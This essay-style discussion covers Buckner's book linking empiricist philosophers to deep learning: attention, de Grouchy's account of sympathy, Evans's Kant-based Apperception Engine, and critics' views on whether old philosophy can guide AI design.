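The result for "it" is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30 = 14.2. Most of the weight goes to "dog", so the network's representation of "it" draws mainly on information about the dog. A transformer does this many times in parallel, using different queries, keys and values, and repeats the process in each layer.

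The formula for this kind of attention is not specific to language. Shuffling the inputs only reorders the outputs in the same way, so engineers have to add information about word order separately. Buckner includes this kind of attention in a list of domain-general biases that he takes from the AI researchers Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio. In the book, he discusses language as part of his treatment of attention. He suggested on the podcast that the human capacity for grammar might be partly a system of pointers that keeps track of places in a sentence while we process its parts.

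Transformer attention is most like James's in its weighting, since both make some inputs count for more than others. The two are also somewhat alike in prediction. GPT models learn by predicting the next token, and Buckner cites research by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic on how attention contributes to this. They found parts of transformers that continue patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, these parts attend to the earlier B and make B a more likely prediction. This resembles the idea of what is to come in James's account, although that idea helps us perceive the thing when it arrives, whereas the network's prediction is its output.

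James's attention and self-attention differ more in their purpose. For James, attention leaves most things out because the mind can deal with only a little at a time. Standard self-attention compares every word with every other, which means a million scores for a text of 1,000 words, and the softmax gives even irrelevant words a little weight. The network also has no interest in drains, paintings or anything else, and it makes no effort to stay with a dull text. Its weights reflect what reduced its errors in training.

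Buckner reads James partly through the contemporary philosopher Jesse Prinz, which helps explain why he finds a closer match between James's account of attention and the transformer's mechanism. For Prinz, attention makes what we perceive available to working memory, the short-term store we use when we think or report something. Attention in a transformer is a fairly good counterpart, because it makes information from one word available for processing another. Transformers have no such counterpart to the interest and effort that James describes. James was also an unusual empiricist, who thought that humans have more instincts than any other animal.

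### De Grouchy on how sympathy begins

Buckner regards emotion as a weak point of deep learning, and he credits James with seeing how much thinking depends on the body and its feelings. An engineer who trains a system through rewards has to specify how good each outcome is. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but ordinary life has no score, and Buckner calls designing a substitute one of the trickiest "dark arts" in the field. His last historical case is de Grouchy's theory of how people come to care about one another.

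Sophie de Grouchy (1764 to 1822) translated Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* into French and published her own *Letters on Sympathy* with the translation in 1798. Smith had argued that we sympathize mainly by imagining ourselves in another person's situation and feeling something of what we would feel there. De Grouchy thought that he had described sympathy without tracing it to its origin. Sandrine Bergès and Eric Schliesser subtitled their 2019 English edition of the *Letters* "a critical engagement" with Smith.

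De Grouchy began with physical pain. Once we have felt pain, seeing signs of it in someone else revives a general feeling of it in us. Memory and reflection later extend this response to people who are absent and to suffering that is not physical. The response first attaches to particular people in infancy, because an infant depends on a caregiver for everything it needs. The infant comes to associate the caregiver's presence with its own comfort and distress, and gradually extends the bond to others. The *Review of Cameron J. Buckner’s From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* attributes this view to both Smith and de Grouchy, but the emphasis on infancy is mainly hers.

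De Grouchy's account of sympathy suits Buckner better than Hume's would, because Hume's special mechanism for other people's feelings looks like an innate system for one subject. De Grouchy explains sympathy largely through sensation, memory and reflection, which serve many other purposes.

Buckner adds evidence from developmental psychology. *Human infants are coupled in dependency with their caregivers*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes his statement that newborns cannot yet tell "where their body ends and the caregiver's begins". Infants share the caregiver's feelings without inferring them, and change those feelings by crying or smiling. Some recent research suggests that infants develop a map of their own body at the same time as maps of other people's, which might help explain how they come to imitate others.

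### A childhood for machines

Buckner proposes that engineers follow a similar order, first giving a machine reactions that work like emotions, then letting it form attachments to the people who look after it, and only later expecting it to reason about morality. Turing had earlier made a similar suggestion, that programmers should imitate a child's mind and then educate it. Buckner's proposal goes against a common approach that treats social intelligence as a contest in which we work out what others think in order to outwit them.

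Today's language models learn in nearly the opposite order. They first train on an enormous amount of writing, much of it by adults and some of it about ethics, and then further training shapes how they treat people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a suggestion that sounds closer to Buckner's: he wants AI to have a maternal instinct. But this would give the machine the role of the parent, while Buckner wants it to start out as the child. Hinton's idea came up on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains in a conversation with Dana Suskind, who studies how parents affect children's development.

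Buckner describes his suggestions as speculative, and they leave questions open. One question in the reading notes is how anyone could realistically build such a development into a machine if it is innate in people. Another is whether animals that become independent sooner should have less empathy, which would be one way to test the theory.

A more basic difficulty is that dependence alone does not produce sympathy. A machine that gets rewards from its caregiver could learn that a smiling caregiver is more generous, and then learn whatever makes the caregiver smile. That would again be strategic social intelligence. De Grouchy thinks the infant also feels some of the other person's pain. Buckner's remark about newborns suggests how a machine might do something similar. If it could not at first tell its own distress signals from its caregiver's, it would treat both as reasons to act. But an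 engineer would have to connect the two sets of signals in advance. It is unclear whether that connection would count as a general bias, which the DoGMA allows, or as innate knowledge about other people, which it forbids.

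## Whether the history of philosophy can guide engineers, 2023 to 2026

Buckner subtitled his book "What the History of Philosophy Can Teach Us about the Future of Artificial Intelligence", but most of its pairings of a mental faculty with a network use the network to show how the faculty might work. In the opening chapter, he argues that engineers should read old philosophy, and he presents this as an exchange that would benefit both sides.

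### What each side would gain

Philosophers would get explanations that the empiricists could not give. Locke and Hume often asserted that the mind extracts abstract knowledge from experience, but people in their time knew too little about the brain to explain how. Buckner calls these gaps promissory notes. A network can fill such a gap by performing the operation in a physical system that starts with no innate concepts. The network also leaves less room for interpretation than a philosophical slogan, because programmers must specify every step before it will run.

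In Buckner's view, the history of philosophy would give engineers a view of the whole mind. Most faculty-inspired networks add a single faculty, such as memory or imagination, and engineers often concentrate on the next benchmark. Philosophers tried to explain how all the faculties fit together, so Buckner expects them to have anticipated what he calls the control problem. This is the problem of determining which part of a system with many semi-independent parts guides the next action, and how to divide shared resources among the parts.

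DeepMind's Imagination-Augmented Agents largely avoid this problem because their designers set in advance how many steps ahead the agent simulates. A more complete agent would have to decide when a situation deserves long thought and when to repeat something that worked before. It would also need a way to proceed when its memory and simulation conflict. Buckner notes that evolution took millions of years to balance such demands, and he expects a long search in AI too.

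It is less clear how much the old philosophers can help engineers coordinate the modules. Buckner finds in Aristotle and Ibn Sina the idea that higher faculties regulate lower ones, and according to Veselý he also suggests that attention could distribute resources among the modules. These ideas suggest where control might be located, but not when a plan should override a memory.

### Einstein and Leibniz

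Buckner's first precedent is Albert Einstein, who read Hume's *Treatise* in a reading group around 1902 and 1903. According to special relativity, two events can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another moving relative to the first. Einstein wrote in 1946 that reading Hume and the physicist Ernst Mach had "decisively furthered" this discovery. Kant had thought absolute simultaneity followed from concepts we have prior to experience. According to Buckner, Einstein reasoned that if we learn even these concepts from experience, they might fail in extreme conditions, such as near the speed of light.

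His second precedent is Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who proposed in 1943 that networks of simple units could carry out logical operations. They idolised Leibniz, who thought the mind works with an innate logical calculus. Their work inspired both John von Neumann, after whom the standard design of digital computers is named, and Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks.

These cases show that scientists can get something valuable from old philosophy, but not that empiricists are the best source. Buckner presents the second case as a success for the nativist side, since neural networks, which he uses to defend empiricism, owe something to two admirers of a rationalist. Einstein got from Hume a reason to doubt a concept that others regarded as certain, which is a different kind of help from a plan for building a memory. Two famous successes are also weak evidence of how often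 such reading helps, since scientists who read Hume and got nothing from it rarely write about it.

### The missing third model

Buckner uses several theories of how a network can help explain the mind. The most demanding comes from the philosopher Lisa Miracchi, who in 2019 recommended building three models:

- An agent model describes the mental ability, such as perception or reasoning.
- A basis model describes the artificial system in computational, physical or behavioural terms.
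- A generative model explains how features of the system make a difference to the ability.

The agent model of abstraction might begin with Locke's observation that people can apply one general idea to triangles of every shape. The basis model would describe a convolutional network, with its filters and pooling. The generative model would have to explain, for instance, how wider pooling changes the range of triangles that the network treats alike, and whether anything in the brain has the same effect on people.

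Buckner says that the philosophy and psychology in his book help supply agent models and that computer science supplies basis models. He grants that the models linking the two kinds are still largely unknown, and hopes that research groups will develop them. This is a large concession, because without those linking models an engineer would know which ability to aim for but not which part of the network to change.

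### Three claims with unequal support

Buckner argues that the historical empiricists described functions that networks now perform, that the networks' success supports these philosophers, and that reading them can lead to new designs.

The comparison of functions holds up best in broad terms. In the book's abstract, Buckner attributes recent advances to added functions that model the processing historical empiricists ascribed to the mental faculties. That could be true even if no engineer had read them. The match is looser in details, such as the effort that James thought attention can require.

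Whether a network's success supports an empiricist depends on what the empiricist's opponent believes. One network that learns grammar without innate rules is enough to refute someone who thinks that no system could do so. But if the opponent thinks that children in fact have such rules, the network also has to learn in roughly the way a child does.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, make this distinction. They cite an experiment with language models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were adjacent. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words came between them. In another experiment, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal states impaired this ability. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models count against the view that nobody could learn syntax from data even in principle. But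 they do not think the models directly challenge the argument that children need innate constraints, because the models learn from text, and from orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters. Small models trained on more childlike data would be better evidence.

Buckner's stated aim for the book was modest enough to be compatible with this concession. He would consider the book a success if it convinced readers that whether human-like AI needs innate, domain-specific structures is an open question. He also objects to critics who compare machines with an idealised picture of human performance, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation".

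There is much less evidence that reading the philosophers leads to new designs. In the book's pairings, the network already existed when Buckner matched it with a philosopher, so the pairings are not evidence that an engineer would have got the idea from the text. Convolutional networks come closest to an exception, because Buckner says their first builders saw themselves as motivated by empiricism. But he also says that the critical structure, in which filters alternate with pooling, came from research on brain anatomy. The builders would not have got that structure from a general belief in learning from experience.

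### What the reviewers concluded

In their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Bruce Rushing and Daniel Herrmann similarly conclude that the book "succeeds admirably" in showing how machine learning can inform philosophy, but falls short in showing how the history of philosophy can guide machine learning. They want a more precise statement of the DoGMA, and they say Buckner gives engineers no way to tell which historical ideas to adopt and which to avoid.

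Rushing and Herrmann's main example is Ibn Sina. Once Buckner sets aside the mistaken anatomy, he is left with a hierarchy that turns sensory information into increasingly abstract formats. Engineers already know that hierarchical processing is a good strategy. The memory systems that Buckner describes drew on cognitive science, which offers more detailed and plausible accounts than Ibn Sina's. Rushing and Herrmann find the proposal based on Smith and de Grouchy more novel, but think it needs more development before engineers could use it.

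Engineers have probably absorbed the broad ideas from the history of philosophy already, and many of the detailed ones are false. This leaves Buckner with few useful ideas to offer, since each would have to be specific enough to change a design, still plausible today and not already familiar. Buckner could reply that if old ideas reached engineers through cognitive science, philosophy did guide them, only indirectly. That may well be true, but it gives today's engineers a reason to read cognitive science rather than Ibn Sina.

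Veselý is more favourable. He recommends the book and thinks the DoGMA could serve as a general map for designing intelligent systems. But he sees a possible weakness in how the evidence thins after the chapter on Locke, and he objects that the DoGMA is very general and that nobody has implemented it as a whole.

Veselý's complaint that Buckner does not explicitly discuss many rival cognitive architectures is only partly fair. In the first chapter, Buckner compares his proposal with ACT-R, Soar and two others, and he mentions that some versions of ACT-R had components for many of the faculties on his list. But the comparison is little more than a paragraph long and does not examine how these systems coordinate their parts. In ACT-R, for example, a central set of rules selects one action at a time based on what the modules currently make available. An engineer facing the control problem would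 probably learn more from that working solution than from Aristotle's hierarchy.

### The philosopher of the week

Buckner calls the book's format "philosopher of the week". He says that concentrating on one empiricist for each faculty, rather than surveying a dozen, gives readers enough depth while avoiding "entrapment in the details of particular interpretive disputes".

A historian could accept this if Buckner used the texts only as a source of ideas. A misreading of Locke can still suggest a good network, and the test would be whether the network works. But Buckner also claims that nativists have misread Locke and Hume as early behaviourists, and that his DoGMA continues Hume's own project. Those claims depend on what the philosophers meant, so he cannot defend them without entering the disputes about how to read them. He does enter some of these disputes. For example, he sides with Demeter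 on whether Hume's faculties are real.

The format also creates a selection effect, because Buckner chooses the most suitable philosopher for each faculty. This makes empiricism look more like a plan for modern AI than it would if he had followed one philosopher through all the faculties. Locke on memory or James on sympathy might have fitted less well. Buckner acknowledges that other traditions could have been used, and suggests that someone could write a similar book using Buddhist philosophers such as Dharmakīrti.

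No specialist historian of Locke, Hume or Ibn Sina appears to have reviewed the book, and Buckner does not seem to have published a reply to Rushing and Herrmann or to Veselý. He did discuss the book with critics at the 2024 meeting of the Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology, on a panel that included Raphaël Millière, later his co-author.

### A machine built from Kant

Richard Evans, a researcher at DeepMind, did what Buckner recommends, but with Kant, who was not an empiricist. In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) treats part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* as the blueprint for a machine learning system. Following Kant, he defines making sense of a stream of sensory data as reinterpreting it as showing a world of objects that persist over time and have attributes that change according to general laws.

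The engine takes a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a short symbolic program that explains it. The program also has to satisfy Kant's "unity conditions", which require, among other things, that relations connect the elements of the experience. The following made-up case has two lamps, A and B:

| Time | Lamp A | Lamp B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off |
| 2 | off | on |
| 3 | on | missing |
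| 4 | off | on |

A suitable theory would contain two objects, a relation that links them, and two laws. A switches at every step, and B takes the state A had one step earlier. Since A was off at time 2, B must have been off at time 3. The laws also predict that at time 5, A will be on and B off.

*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) tested the engine on tasks including simple tunes, sequences from intelligence tests and objects that pass out of sight. The engine had to predict later readings, work out earlier ones and fill in missing ones, and it did much better than the neural networks it was compared with. Evans attributes its ability to learn from very little data to Kant's conditions, which rule out many possible theories in advance. But the comparison cannot show how much Kant's conditions contributed, because the engine also differs from the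 neural networks in using symbolic programs.

The engine also has limits. Evans grants that logic-based systems generally struggle with noisy data and large datasets, and he wants to combine them with neural networks. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) notes that the engine could find much larger programs than the best comparable systems, and mentions techniques that might let it handle harder problems. Soeteman (2022), in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, went back to the *Critique* for ideas for extending the engine.

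Evans anticipated the objection that Rushing and Herrmann later made to Buckner. He wrote that a computer scientist might assume engineers had already absorbed anything important in Kant. He answered by stating Kant's theory precisely enough to run as a program and then testing it, which nobody has done for Buckner's DoGMA.

To be this precise, Evans had to take sides in disputes over interpretation. Scholars disagree about whether Kant's "intuitions", our representations of particular things, relate the mind directly to physical objects or are purely mental. Evans chose the second reading, partly because it gives the mind more to do. He added that he could program it, whereas it was unclear how anyone could program the first. A Kant scholar may object to choosing an interpretation partly because it can be programmed, but Evans states his choice and his reasons openly.

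Evans's engine is good evidence that an old text can shape a design, and it is the clearest case of a philosopher guiding an engineer. This is awkward for Buckner, who sides with the empiricists and classes Evans as a quasi-rationalist because Evans wants to program in Kant's assumptions about space, time and causality.

### Language models and added faculties

Since the book appeared, Buckner has worked increasingly on language models. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, a 2025 draft, he argues that a pure language model such as GPT-3 knows both too much and too little to resemble a person. It has absorbed the writing of millions of people with different views, but lacks lasting memories, stable goals and an imagination in which to work through new possibilities. A chatbot may reply angrily to a user's insult, for example, but no trace of the anger remains if someone deletes the insult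 from the text.

Buckner suggests using the language model to coordinate the other modules, much as inner speech helps people. The idea comes mainly from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children talk to themselves to guide their actions and gradually turn this talk into silent thought. A child learning to tie shoelaces might recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the next step. This answer to the control problem is more concrete than the one in the book's first chapter, but it comes from twentieth-century psychology. The draft opens with a quotation from Plato, whom Buckner had placed at the nativist end of his scale.

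Developers have added parts that resemble some of the faculties. Buckner mentions memory modules, planning by simulation, and "scratchpads" on which a model writes and revises its intermediate steps. These additions support his view that a language model benefits from more than predicting the next word, but not all of them are modules in his sense. A scratchpad can be just more text for the same network to read, with no wiring pattern or learning rule of its own.

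It is hard to tell whether such additions or scale did more for today's leading systems, because developers often change both at once. Language models owe much to scale, since they often first train on trillions of words of text. Measuring what a memory module contributes would require testing the same model with and without it.

One of Buckner's own examples suggests that scale can replace specialised modules. He presents Taming Transformers, an image system, as a case of different modules achieving more together than apart. A convolutional network recognises parts of a picture, and a transformer learns how they fit together. But he adds that engineers now often prefer to use a transformer alone, depending partly on how much data they have. Where the transformer works better alone, the convolutional network is unnecessary, and so is the built-in bias towards convolution that he had defended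 as a general empiricist resource.

Buckner's 2018 test case, the chair, also appears in research that gives machines something like imagination. *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Gan, 2025) describes a robot system that builds a three-dimensional model of an object and simulates dropping a human figure onto it. If the figure comes to rest in a sitting position, the system classifies the object as a chair. After training on only 30 examples, it classified 97% of 300 test images correctly. The best convolutional network in Gan's comparison reached 86.3%, ahead of another that had trained on almost 10,000 examples.

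This resembles the use of simulated experience that Fodor found in Hume, but Gan traces the approach to the psychologist James Gibson, who thought that animals perceive objects in terms of what they can do with them. The system would also break Buckner's rules, because its designers gave it a definition of a chair. Evans credits Kant, but no designer of a leading AI system is known to have credited Locke, Hume, Ibn Sina, James or de Grouchy with an architecture.

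PhilPeople lists several other papers by Buckner since the book. One from 2024 examines arguments that there is no sharp boundary between memory for events and memory for facts, which bears on how many memory modules engineers should build. Another discusses ways of interpreting a network by intervening in its internal states and observing what changes. Such experiments, like the one that erased information about singular and plural, could help build the generative models that the book lacked, because they show which features of a network affect what it can do. Researchers would still need comparable evidence about the brain to connect the results with human faculties.
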